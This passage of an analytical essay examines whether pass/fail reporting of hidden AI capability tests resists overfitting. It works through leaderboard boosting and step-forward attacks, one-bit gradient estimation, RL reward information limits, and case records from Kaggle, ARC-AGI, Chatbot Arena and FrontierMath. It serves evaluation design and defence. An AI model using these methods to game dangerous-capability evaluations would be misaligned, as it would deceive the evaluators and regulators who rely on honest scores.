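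How fast the error shrinks depends on the noise. If each answer is right with the same probability however close the two settings are, the error can shrink exponentially as the number of answers grows. But if close settings are hard to tell apart, progress slows near the best point, where the differences are small. With Gaussian noise in the scores, no method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than √(*d*/*T*), where *T* is the number of answers. Halving the error then takes four times as many answers.

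The table shows how the number of answers grows with *d* and with ε, the shortfall from the best score. It leaves out constants and some logarithmic factors.

| Result | Condition | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Jamieson and colleagues, limit for any method | Equally reliable answers | *d* log(1/ε) |
| Their own method | Equally reliable answers | *d* log²(1/ε) |
| Their limit for any method | Gaussian noise in the scores | *d*/ε² |
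| Their own method | Gaussian noise in the scores | *d*³/ε² |
| Cai and colleagues | Equally reliable answers, compressible gradient | *s*/ε^1.5 |

The 2026 method for language models has a similar guarantee without requiring a single best point. The number of answers it needs grows with *s* log(2*d*/*s*)/ε², but here ε is the remaining steepness. The theorem also assumes that every answer is correct.

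The 2012 paper also shows that people who see noisy scores can't reduce their error faster than 1/√*T*, the same limit as for people who see only comparisons. This is a problem for threshold-only reporting, because hiding the numbers and giving only comparisons leaves the rate of progress the same, although it may raise the total number of evaluations needed by a factor that depends on *d*.

But a threshold-only report gives less information than a direct comparison of two models, because it compares one model with a fixed line. Two reports show which model was better only if one model passed and the other failed, and chance decided neither result. The theory therefore applies most directly to a developer whose starting model is at the threshold, because each report then compares the changed model with the original.

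Noise also weakens the one-bit gradient estimate. If each report is correct with probability *p*, some changes get the wrong sign, and the uphill part of the sum shrinks to 2*p* − 1 times its original length while the sideways part stays the same. The developer then needs 1/(2*p* − 1)² times as many reports for the same accuracy. The guarantee from Cai and colleagues depends on *p* in the same way. At 60% reliability, the developer needs 25 times as many reports, and the cosine for ten design choices and 100 reports falls from 0.93 to 0.45.

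If chance moves the score by about ten tasks between runs, as in the earlier 400-task example, a developer whose changes typically move the expected score by five tasks needs about five times as many reports as without noise. A developer whose changes typically move it by one task needs about 100 times as many. Larger changes are easier to distinguish from noise, but they also increase the error in Theorem 2, because the gradient may change over that distance. Noise also makes the binary search less reliable. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright found that their attack became unstable against a defence that added randomness to the classifier, and they had to use a coarser search.

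### Choosing among candidates

A developer can improve a model using its own data and tests, where it has exact scores and gradients. It can train several versions this way and use the hidden test's pass-or-fail reports only to choose among them.

Choosing among finished models takes far fewer reports because the number of weights no longer matters. Identifying one of 16 models takes four bits, whether each has a thousand weights or a trillion. In their 2012 proof, Jamieson and colleagues replace the search for the best point with a choice among *M* possibilities, and the information required grows with log *M*. Representing a search in *d* dimensions takes at least 2^(*d*/8) possibilities, so the number of yes-or-no answers needed grows with *d*. A developer with 16 finished models has already ruled out almost all of those possibilities.

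Without noise, 16 reports show which of the 16 models pass. If the developer is confident about the models' order from weakest to strongest, five reports are enough to find the weakest one that passes or to learn that none do.

To estimate roughly how much this could help, suppose the 16 models' hidden scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of four percentage points, and chance doesn't affect the reports. With exact scores, the developer could pick the best model, which on average would score about 7.1 points above the mean. If the threshold is at the mean and the developer picks any model that passes, the expected gain is about 3.2 points. If the threshold is high enough that only one model in 16 typically passes, the expected gain rises to about 4.9 points. Using the same 16 reports to estimate a gradient for a billion weights would give an estimate with a cosine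 similarity of 0.0001 to the true gradient.

As with the 100 training recipes earlier, stopping at the first pass doesn't prevent this kind of selection, and the developer can submit the candidates with the best in-house scores first. But the method works only if the threshold falls among the candidates' scores. If all 16 fail, the developer learns only that none was good enough.

Noise matters less when the candidates are far apart. With 400 tasks and a 50% threshold, a model that can solve 45% of tasks and one that can solve 55% each get the correct result about 98% of the time. Models at 49% and 51% get the correct result only about two-thirds of the time, and the developer would need around 25 reports on each to be 95% sure which side of the threshold it is on.

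### Confirming one decision

The least demanding use is checking a single change with two reports, as in the earlier example of the chemistry papers. The developer doesn't need to search for a direction, so the dimension calculation offers no protection.

Suppose the change raises the model's ability from 47% to 53%, and the threshold is 50%. The developer would see a fail followed by a pass about 78% of the time. If the change did nothing, the developer would see that sequence at most 25% of the time. If the developer initially thought these two cases equally likely, seeing the sequence once would raise the odds that the change helped to at least three to one. Seeing it in three separate pairs of runs (six reports) would raise them to about 30 to one.

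## Experiments that optimise against one-bit feedback

Researchers have tested what people can achieve using only yes-or-no answers on competition leaderboards, on image classifiers and in training language models. The results range from a worthless leaderboard submission with a good score to real gains in a language model's mathematical skill.

### Scoring well by guessing

Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, typically publishes the test questions and hides only the answers. Competitors submit one label per question. When Blum and Hardt studied the site, its leaderboard showed scores to five decimal places. Their "boosting attack" on the leaderboard doesn't need a working model.

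The attacker submits many lists of random yes-or-no labels and keeps those in which at most half the labels are wrong (a loss of at most 1/2). For each question, the final list uses the answer that most of the kept lists gave. Each kept list is right slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages.

Blum and Hardt prove that with *k* submissions and *n* hidden labels, the final list usually beats a loss of 1/2 by at least a constant times √(*k*/*n*). They tested the attack on 12,000 random labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000, and the attacker didn't need to know which. Under Kaggle's rule, which shows every score, the final list looked much better than chance on the leaderboard but got only about half of the other 8,000 labels right. Coarser scores would not have helped much, since the proof still holds when the leaderboard rounds to the nearest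 1.6 percentage points.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder, a leaderboard that changes only after a clear improvement, resisted the attack far better. They adapted the attack to keep only the lists that set a new record. But each record makes the next one harder to set, so the number of records grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, leaving few lists to combine by vote. The resulting error was no larger than they would expect from the luckiest of the random lists.

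In the attack on Kaggle's rule, the attacker saw exact scores but used only whether each one reached 50%. A threshold-only report with a 50% threshold reveals the same thing, so hiding the exact scores does not stop the attack.

Suppose an attacker gets 400 such reports on 4,000 labels. A random list gets 2,000 labels right on average, with a standard deviation of about 32. About 200 lists pass, and those get about 2,025 right on average, or 50.6%. If *B* lists vote on *n* labels, the apparent accuracy of the result is roughly

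Φ(√(2*B*/π*n*)),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls less than *z* standard deviations above its mean. For 200 lists this gives 57%. The failed lists are useful too, because reversing every answer in a list that is mostly wrong makes it mostly right. With all 400 lists voting, the apparent accuracy rises to 60%. On fresh questions, the accuracy stays at 50%.

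This is the same one-bit gradient estimate, applied to labels instead of weights. By the counting argument, no method could average much more than 68% correct from 400 reports, because a list that is 68% correct already contains about 400 bits of information about 4,000 random labels.

Smaller tests are easier to attack. With 400 yes-or-no questions, an attacker would reach an apparent accuracy of about 65% after 100 reports and about 79% after 400. Retiring the test set after the first passing result would stop this attack too.

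### What the attack needs

As with the gradient estimate, the scores have to fall on both sides of the threshold. Random answers to yes-or-no questions score on both sides when the threshold is 50%. If the threshold were 55% on the 4,000 labels, fewer than one random list in a billion would pass, and the attacker would learn almost nothing from 400 fails. Random answers to questions with four options average 25%, far below a 50% threshold. The attacker would first need a submission that scored close to the threshold, such as the answers of a reasonably capable model.

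The attacker also has to control the answer to each item. This is easy when the questions are public and a submission is a list of labels. But an enclave hides the prompts, and retraining the model changes many answers at once, so the developer can't choose which answers change. Guessing also doesn't help on many tests of dangerous abilities. A random string of text won't exploit a software flaw, so the developer could only spoil answers the model would have got right.

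Submitters could recover some control with code that varies its answers according to the wording of each prompt, which is another reason to review the code before a run.

A developer would gain little from a falsely high score on a test of dangerous abilities. *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues, 2016) describes two other motives a contestant might have for attacking a leaderboard: to discourage rivals with an unbeatable score, or to reconstruct the hidden answers and use them as extra training data. The second motive also applies to capability evaluations. An answer key that is 60% right is of little use, but it becomes more accurate with more reports.

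### The step-forward attack on the Ladder

Chaibub Neto and his co-authors work on biomedical competitions, where patient data are scarce and hidden test sets can be small. Contestants might have to predict patients' scores on a memory test from hundreds of brain measurements. The team found that the Ladder can fail badly under these conditions.

In a simple first attack, the attacker submitted one small model for each measurement and combined the measurements that seemed to work best. This defeated a leaderboard that showed every score but did little against the Ladder, which reveals only a few useful measurements before its record becomes hard to beat.

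The step-forward attack works in rounds. After the first round, the attacker keeps only the measurement that last set a new record. In the next round, each submission combines that measurement with one of the others. Some of these combinations beat the record again, so the Ladder continues to reveal information.

The team simulated 120 patients with 1,000 measurements each and shuffled the outcomes, so the measurements had no real relationship to them. The leaderboard used about 40 of the patients. After ten rounds, or 9,955 submissions, the attacker's model had an error of about 0.4 on the leaderboard. Always guessing the average gives an error of about 1 on this scale, and the model should do roughly the same on new patients.

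They also tested the attack on brain scans from 628 people in an Alzheimer's study, again with shuffled outcomes. The gap between apparent and real performance grew over two to five rounds. The gap was smaller when the Ladder required stronger evidence of an improvement before changing the record.

The attacker needs to know only when the record changes, not the new score, so a one-bit notice of each new record would be enough. A fixed threshold gives this particular attack less information, because once a model passes comfortably, its improved versions all pass too.

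Chaibub Neto and colleagues responded with a variant called LadderBoot, which adds noise to the published score. It draws test cases at random from the hidden set, allowing repeats, until it has a new set of the same size. It then calculates the model's score on that set, repeats the process and publishes the average. With ten repetitions, the noise made it hard to see when the record had changed, but with 100 or 1,000, the average was too precise to hide the change.

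An attacker can still average out the noise by submitting the same model many times, so the team suggests rejecting identical submissions and limiting the total number. With those precautions, they think an organiser who now allows three submissions might safely allow 30 or 300.

LadderBoot would have to be changed to protect a threshold-only report. It adds noise to the published number but uses an exact comparison to decide whether the record has changed. If the evaluator published only the result of that comparison, the attacker would see none of the noise. The evaluator would have to randomise the comparison itself, for example by marking each submission on a different random sample of tasks, and some reports would then be wrong.

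### How far one bit goes against an image classifier

The boosting and step-forward attacks produce good scores without real ability. HopSkipJumpAttack, the source of the one-bit gradient estimate, uses yes-or-no answers to solve a real optimisation problem. The attacker starts with an image that the classifier mislabels and moves it closer to the original image while keeping the wrong label.

Chen and colleagues measured success by the distance between the final image and the original. To calculate this distance, they scaled each colour value to between 0 and 1, squared the changes, added them up and took the square root. The table gives the median distance for images from ImageNet, which consist of 150,528 numbers each, and from CIFAR-10, which consist of 3,072. Both classifiers were ResNets, a standard type of network.

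| Images and goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, any wrong label | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, one chosen wrong label | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |
| CIFAR-10, any wrong label | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, one chosen wrong label | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |

Digital images usually store colours on a scale from 0 to 255. For ImageNet, a distance of 9.75 corresponds to a typical change of about six steps on that scale, and 0.84 to about half a step, which a person would not notice.

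An older method called Boundary Attack also uses only labels, but it discards every change that fails. Its median distance for the first row of the table was 36.86 after 1,000 queries and 2.71 after 20,000. HopSkipJumpAttack makes more progress with the same number of queries because it also uses the results of failed changes, much as the boosting attacker gains by reversing failed guesses.

Chen and his co-authors also compared HopSkipJumpAttack with attacks that can read the classifier's weights and calculate exact gradients. On ImageNet, HopSkipJumpAttack needed 10,000 to 15,000 queries to reach comparable distances. But this comparison favours HopSkipJumpAttack, which could produce any wrong label while the gradient-based attacks had to produce a chosen one. When it also had to produce a chosen label on ImageNet, it didn't match the gradient-based attacks within the limit of 25,000 queries.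 On CIFAR-10, it matched them at this harder task after 5,000 to 10,000 queries.

So a patient attacker can do a lot with one-bit answers, even when changing more than 100,000 numbers. But the conditions are much easier than in a capability evaluation, because an ordinary classifier always gives the same answer for the same image, and the attacker can return to the decision boundary whenever the search drifts from it.

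Queries to an online service can also be fast. According to Chen and colleagues, Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute, enough for 15,000 queries in under nine minutes. Each run in the 2024 enclave pilot took 28 minutes, so 15,000 threshold-only reports at that rate would take nearly ten months of continuous work. Chen and colleagues add that a service can look for large numbers of similar queries and block them. An evaluator could likewise refuse a long series of nearly identical models, although it might need access to the weights to recognise them.

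### Training language models on right-or-wrong rewards

Developers now routinely train language models with one-bit feedback. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the model writes a solution, and a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong. Policy-gradient methods then make the word choices in successful attempts more likely and those in unsuccessful attempts less likely. A common one, GRPO, has the model try each problem several times and compares each reward with the average for that problem.

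Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) estimates that such methods learn at most about one bit per attempt. The change to the weights is the product of two factors. The first depends on the text the model wrote and can be calculated without knowing the reward. The second, called the advantage, compares the reward with what was expected. Only the advantage carries new information about which answers are right, and it carries at most log₂ *B* bits if it can take *B* different values.

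In one of the lab's experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset, for a total of about 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned from 5.3 million attempts, or up to 5.3 million bits.

Training on existing text provides far more information than a pass-or-fail reward. Thinking Machines Lab estimates about one bit per token, and Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* uses a figure of about three. A written solution can be thousands of tokens long, so a model trained to reproduce it could receive thousands of bits, while a model that wrote the same solution and was rewarded for it would receive at most one.

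A model learns at most one bit per attempt from pass-or-fail feedback, and it learns nothing from a problem it never solves, because every attempt gets the same reward. This limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods. A system that learned to predict what it would observe during an attempt could learn more.

If rewards carry so little information, a small addition to the model should be able to store what it learns from them. Thinking Machines Lab tested this with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the smallest ordinary add-on has about 3 million parameters. Training it worked as well as training all 8 billion weights, on both MATH and the easier GSM8K problems. This fits the estimate, though it doesn't measure how many bits the model learned.

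Finding even a tiny update can take a lot of feedback. Morris and colleagues found the 13-number update described earlier by training on 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each, and going through the set three times. One training run therefore used 90,000 right-or-wrong results to find a 208-bit update, which is more than 400 results for each bit. They also tried seven learning rates, with three runs for each.

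Some of the gain may have come from how the model presented its answers. In that experiment, training raised the model's GSM8K score from 76% to 91%. In a second set of experiments, which used harder training problems, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training, and a 13-number update raised its score only to 91.8%. Morris and his co-authors suggest that the training may mainly have changed the model's style, for example by making it write longer solutions.

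### What right-or-wrong rewards fail to teach

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured what a model stores when it learns from rewards and when it learns from example answers. They trained the same small add-on to a 0.5-billion-parameter model both ways, on 2,000 questions each time. The reward-based training used GRPO, with eight attempts per question and three passes through the questions, giving up to 48,000 right-or-wrong results.

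The first task was adding three-digit numbers, which the untrained model did correctly 77% of the time. Both methods raised this to about 95%. To measure memorisation, the team compared how well each model predicted the answers it had trained on with how well it predicted answers to other sums. They then subtracted the corresponding difference for models trained on a separate set of sums. By this measure, the model trained on examples had stored about 193 bits specific to its training questions, and the one trained on rewards had stored about 57 bits.

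For the second task, the team hid secret codes among the training answers. A question might ask for a user's code, which the model could not work out from the prompt. The model trained on examples stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes and 60% of that in the eight-digit codes. The model trained on rewards stored none of the information in either set of codes.

It almost never guessed the codes, so it almost never received a reward. Even in 1,536 attempts at each of the two-digit codes that appeared most often, it was right between zero and ten times per code. Its predictions moved slightly towards the codes it had guessed correctly, but on average they still gave the right code a lower probability than a random two-digit guess would have.

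Right-or-wrong rewards therefore mostly strengthen answers that a model already gives some of the time. This limit also determines how well hashmarks, Bricman's tests with hashed answers, resist training. Tan and colleagues tested only one small model on two artificial tasks, and note that longer training or other kinds of reward could lead the model to store more.

A model that stores little about its training problems can't have memorised many of them. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses this to prove a guarantee about performance on new problems. Its proof resembles the transcript proofs but counts the bits needed to describe the trained model. A simplified version of the proof applies to the 13-number update, which has only 2²⁰⁸ possible values. With 7,500 independently drawn problems, there is less than a 5% chance that the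 model's success rate on them is more than ten percentage points above its true rate. For an update of a million bits, the same calculation gives no guarantee.

### Millions of bits and a handful of bits

This training worked, which shows that one-bit feedback can improve a model if the developer gets enough of it and knows what each bit refers to. The table compares the experiments with the earlier example of a threshold-only test.

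| Use of one-bit feedback | Number of answers | What each answer covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold-only reports, stopping at the first pass | At most 100 | One model's results on 400 tasks |
| Boosting attack, worked example | 400 | A list of 4,000 labels |
| Step-forward attack on simulated data | 9,955 | One model's error on about 40 patients |
| HopSkipJumpAttack, matching gradient-based attacks on ImageNet | 10,000 to 15,000 | One image |
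| 13-number update, one training run | 90,000 | One attempt at one problem |
| Reinforcement learning on MATH | 320,000 | One attempt at one problem |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 5.3 million | One attempt at one problem |

The 100 reports in the top row carry at most 6.7 bits between them, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero received up to about 800,000 times as much.

A threshold-only report is also a much less informative training reward than results for individual tasks. In reinforcement learning, the developer can read each attempt and knows whether it succeeded, whereas a threshold-only report combines 400 attempts that the developer may not be able to see. If a model has an even chance of solving each task, getting one task right raises its chance of reaching a 50% threshold by only about four percentage points. A developer would need hundreds of reports to learn as much about that task as from a single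 right-or-wrong result.

None of this limits the training a developer can do on its own problems. Thinking Machines Lab and Morris and colleagues used public problems with known answers, so they could check as many attempts as they could run. A hidden test provides comparable rewards only if the evaluator releases results for individual tasks. If the evaluator reports a result for each of 400 tasks, a developer would need 800 submissions to collect the 320,000 right-or-wrong results that the MATH experiment used. If the evaluator reports only one result for the whole test, the developer would need 320,000 submissions.

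## Records of hidden test sets used many times

Competitions and leaderboards have scored thousands of submissions on the same hidden tests, and their records show how much information leaked when most participants weren't trying to extract it. Nearly all of them released graded scores, which reveal at least as much as pass-or-fail reports on the same test, because anyone who sees a score can work out whether it reached a given threshold. If a series of scores did no harm, pass-or-fail reports on the same submissions would have done none either, and they might have been safe even where the scores did harm.

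### A replay of 1,785 submissions

Blum and Hardt obtained the submission files from Kaggle's Photo Quality Prediction challenge. Its test set had 12,000 items. Kaggle used 3,600 of them for the public leaderboard, which 200 teams could see during the contest, and kept 8,400 for the private ranking that decided the winner. Blum and Hardt recomputed both rankings from 1,785 submissions, using the Ladder in place of Kaggle's rule.

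The rankings hardly changed. Among the top ten, the sixth and eighth entries swapped places on the private leaderboard, and the fifth, sixth and seventh changed order on the public one. On the private data, only two of the nine runners-up from the public top ten differed significantly from the leader, so these small changes in rank mean little.

The 50 leading submissions did slightly worse on the public items than on the private ones. If the teams had overfitted to the public items, their submissions would have done better on those. Blum and Hardt split the private items in half at random 20 times and found that chance alone could explain a difference of that size.

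A test of this size is vulnerable to the boosting attack described earlier, but ordinary use by 200 teams, with an average of nine submissions each, did it no visible harm. Pass-or-fail reports on the same submissions would have been at least as safe. The replay can't show what the teams would have submitted if they had seen less, because they chose every submission after seeing Kaggle's scores.

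### The Kaggle meta-analysis

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 Kaggle classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Of these, 34 used plain accuracy as the score. Kaggle mixes the public and private test items, so contestants shouldn't know which are which, and they learn their private scores only after the contest ends. The gap between a submission's public and private scores therefore estimates overfitting.

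In 33 of the 34 accuracy contests, public and private scores rose together and stayed close. The largest contest had 35,247 submissions and showed almost no gap. Roelofs and colleagues also looked at the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting should be worst. In a contest run by the insurer Allstate, this group's public accuracy was about one percentage point higher than its private accuracy. In a speech-recognition contest, private accuracy was higher by about the same amount.

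In a stricter test, the team calculated how often randomly dividing each submission's mistakes would produce a gap as large as the real one. Large gaps were more common than expected by chance in most of the contests they examined closely, especially among the top submissions. But with more than 100,000 test items, even a tiny gap is statistically significant. The calculation also treats similar submissions as independent, which exaggerates the evidence.

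Five accuracy contests had much larger gaps:

- One, on robots detecting surfaces, had public and private items that were not comparable random samples.
- One had about 4,000 brain recordings, but they came from only seven people.
- One had a public test set of just 90 items.
- Two had private test sets of 209 and 100 items.

Roelofs and colleagues set these aside as flawed contests. They suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for a test that people will reuse, and they question whether limiting reuse makes results more reliable.

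With a test that large, an error of one percentage point would change a pass-or-fail report only for models within about a point of the threshold. But tests of dangerous abilities look more like the contests the team set aside. A set of 400 tasks is one twenty-fifth of the suggested minimum, and overlap between tasks can reduce its effective size further. The meta-analysis provides little evidence that such small sets are safe from overfitting, though it doesn't show that overfitting is common in them, since chance also produces large gaps there.

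### Why ordinary contestants overfit so little

*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes its authors as "deeply surprised" that heavy reuse of test sets had not caused more trouble. It also cites a test of image classifiers on newly collected data, where they ranked in much the same order as they had on ImageNet after years of reuse.

Test set size explains part of this. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) notes that test sets in machine learning typically have at least 10,000 items. For a model that gets half its answers right, chance moves the score by about half a percentage point on a 10,000-item test, compared with 2.5 points on 400 tasks. A contestant who makes many submissions and keeps the best score therefore gains less from luck on the larger test.

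*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives another explanation, which is that contestants submit similar models. If two unrelated models each have an even chance of solving each of 400 tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 14 tasks. If the models instead get the same result on 95% of the tasks, they can differ on only 20, and the standard deviation falls to about 4.5. Trying many near-copies therefore gives a contestant fewer chances to score well by luck. Blum and Hardt found that the best submissions in the photo contest tended to fail on the same items, and Roelofs and colleagues suspect that many contestants trained similar models with the same standard software.

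How people use a leaderboard also matters. Blum and Hardt point out that an analyst who checks only whether a new model clearly beats the previous best is effectively following the Ladder's rule. Most contestants also have no reason to attack the public leaderboard, because the prize depends on the private scores.

*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites theoretical work showing that overfitting through reuse is harder when a question has many possible answers. Learning that one answer is wrong reveals the right one in a yes-or-no test, but rules out only one option when there are a thousand. The same paper studies automated searches, which try many training settings and keep whichever scores best on validation data. It found no overfitting of this kind in about 60% of the searches, but the rest did overfit, although nobody was attacking the test.

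An AI developer could meet only some of these conditions. Successive versions of one model are usually similar, which helps the evaluator. But the test may be small, and a developer that wants to stay below a regulatory threshold has a motive that Kaggle's contestants lacked.

### Ten thousand scores on 100 tasks

ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The organisers used the same 100 private tasks in four major competitions between 2020 and 2024. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the second version of the test, estimates that contestants received about 10,000 scores from those tasks.

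The boosting attack works better with more submissions per hidden item, so that ratio is a rough guide to exposure. By this measure, the ARC tasks were far more exposed than the hidden items in the large Kaggle contests.

| Hidden test set | Scores or reports | Hidden items behind each | Reports per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle, voting outcomes | 35,247 | 249,344 | 0.14 |
| Kaggle, Allstate purchases | 24,532 | 59,657 | 0.41 |
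| Kaggle, photo quality | 1,785 | 3,600 | 0.50 |
| Kaggle, speech recognition | 24,263 | 3,171 | 7.7 |
| ARC-AGI-1 private tasks | About 10,000 | 100 | About 100 |
| Worked example, pass or fail | 100 | 400 | 0.25 |

*ARC-AGI-2* describes how the leak could work. A team changes its program, sees whether the score rises, and gradually learns what kinds of puzzle the hidden set contains. Over thousands of attempts, programs could become tuned to those 100 puzzles. The paper calls this a "substantial risk" but doesn't measure it. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that the test's own authors say it is now overfit.

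The leakage appears to have been limited. The three best final scores in 2024 averaged 44.5%, so the leading teams had not reconstructed the answers. Random guessing doesn't work on these puzzles, because the solver has only two attempts to get every cell of the grid right.

A score out of 100 carries at most 6.7 bits, so 10,000 scores could have revealed up to about 67,000 bits. Reporting each score only as a pass or fail would have lowered this limit to 10,000 bits, and also stopping at the first pass would have lowered it to 13. With a threshold of 85%, teams at the 2024 level would probably have seen only fails, so they could not have told which of their changes helped.

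The organisers changed the design for the second version to use two separate hidden sets of 120 tasks each (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). Contestants saw their scores on a "semi-private" set during the contest, while a fully private set decided the final results. The 2025 contest drew 15,154 entries, and the winner scored 24% on the private set. Teams could still tune their programs to the semi-private tasks, but this would have helped them win only if it also improved their results on the private ones.

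Another weakness of the semi-private set is that ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the contest, also uses it to test commercial models and so has to send the tasks to the companies' servers. ARC Prize requires the companies not to retain the data and releases a new version of the test roughly once a year. It also tells companies in its policy that the test is "Not a Development Tool" and that they shouldn't expect repeated rounds of feedback. That rule limits both leakage of the tasks and the feedback companies could use to optimise their models for the test.

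ARC Prize watches for overfitting by comparing results on public and semi-private tasks. Models have had more chance to learn the public tasks, so a narrower gap may mean the semi-private tasks have leaked too. But such gaps are hard to interpret. In *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, the foundation reported that its public tasks seemed easier than its private ones and listed four possible reasons, including small samples, overfitting and uneven difficulty. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found drops of 10% to 20% from public to private tasks, but only 13 of the 66 papers it surveyed reported both results.

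### Twenty-seven variants on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type any prompt they like, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, so there is no fixed set of tasks. The site combines the votes into a score for each model, much like a chess rating. Developers can still use these scores to choose among models, although fresh prompts should make it hard to overfit to the test.

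Singh, Nan and colleagues studied about two million of these comparisons in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). They found that Meta tested 27 private variants in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. Developers could test several variants without publishing the results, then release the best one.

Picking the best of many noisy scores makes a model look better than it is. To demonstrate this, the team submitted two identical copies of a model from Cohere, an AI company. Most of the team worked at Cohere or its research lab. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

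LMArena, which operates the site, disputes much of the paper in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It points out that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, as they should. Singh and colleagues had also simulated a larger effect, given as about 100 points for ten variants in their summary and about 50 points for 20 in their main text. LMArena replies that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. It estimates an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, equivalent to winning 51.6% of votes against an equal opponent, and adds that this advantage disappears as new votes arrive.

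The published margins for the identical copies, about 20 points either way, suggest a larger effect for lightly tested models. If 27 identical variants had margins that wide, the luckiest would score about 20 points too high on average. LMArena promised that if a developer has tested more than ten variants at once, it will label scores "provisional" until 2,000 new votes come in. It also said that its policy, public since March 2024, allows any developer to test several variants.

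In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) was disappointed that LMArena's first replies didn't address the selective publication of results. He wanted the site to state how many variants each developer had tried and what each variant scored.

Pass-or-fail reports would have reduced this advantage without removing it, as in the earlier example of 16 candidate models. Meta could still have released a variant that passed, but it couldn't have told which passing variant was best.

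Singh and colleagues also found a leak unrelated to scores. Developers who run their own models see the prompts that visitors type, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. The team trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same amount of data, varying the share that came from the Arena. Another AI model then judged the copies against a Llama model on ArenaHard, a separate set of 500 Arena prompts.

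| Share of training data from the Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

LMArena objects that the experiment used a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge rather than the Arena itself, so the gain may not carry over to the Arena's human voters. For evaluators, the experiment still points to a risk in letting developers collect tasks during a test, because hiding every score would not have prevented these gains.

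### FrontierMath and access to the answers

The research organisation Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a set of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems, with funding from OpenAI. Epoch AI disclosed the funding publicly only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a high score for its o3 model. It then confirmed that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them.

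As a safeguard, Epoch AI planned to use a holdout set to check whether a model did much better on the problems OpenAI had seen. In January 2025 it said it was still completing a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. It also acknowledged that it should have been more open about its arrangement with OpenAI.

A holdout of that size can reveal only severe overfitting. If a model's expected score is 50% on both 250 familiar problems and 50 held-out ones, the difference between its two scores will have a standard deviation of nearly eight percentage points by chance alone. A threshold-only report on the familiar problems would have hidden nothing from OpenAI, which could mark its own model's answers and calculate the exact score. A pass-or-fail report on the held-out problems could hide the score only if OpenAI couldn't work out the solutions itself.

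### Overfitting and real gains

Most of these records measure overfitting by comparing a reused test with other data. Suppose a developer's score on the 400-task test rises from 40% to 52% over a series of reports, and its final model scores 51% on a large set of new tasks. Leaving chance aside, one point of the rise is overfitting and the other 11 are real improvement. The comparison doesn't show how many of those 11 points came from using the reports, since the developer might have gained them all from its own data and tests.

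The Kaggle results have the same limitation. Private scores rose along with public ones, which reassured Roelofs and colleagues that contestants were making real progress. But both scores would also rise together if the leaderboard were an excellent guide to real improvement, so an evaluator who wants to avoid helping a developer build a dangerous ability can't be reassured by a small gap between them.

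LMArena defends private testing by saying that "Chatbot Arena helps providers identify their best models, and that is a good thing," and that any non-trivial boost has to come from substantial improvements to the model. This defence is reasonable for a general chatbot. But if the test measured skill at making weapons, helping a developer find its best model would be the harm that threshold-only reporting is meant to prevent.

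Narrow gains can also be dangerous. Singh and colleagues treat the rise on ArenaHard as overfitting because MMLU scores did not rise with it, but the model did improve on prompts kept separate from its training data. If a model improved only at unseen questions about growing a virus, its general exam scores would be a poor measure of the danger.

None of these records includes the comparison needed to measure how much reports help. Researchers would need to give similar teams different feedback on the same hidden test (exact scores, pass or fail, or nothing) and then compare the teams' final models on new tasks. Blum and Hardt asked in 2015 whether the Ladder might encourage better submissions by requiring a significant improvement before it shows a new score. If it did, revealing less could lead to both less overfitting and more capable models.

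## How evaluators and developers report thresholds in practice

Outside organisations that test advanced AI models generally publish estimates, reasons and an overall judgement of risk. The developer usually sees more of this evidence than the public does. Threshold-only reporting would reverse that by keeping the score from the developer, so current practice offers no close precedent. But it does show what companies insist on keeping secret and what readers lose when reports tell them too little.

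### METR's reports and their terms

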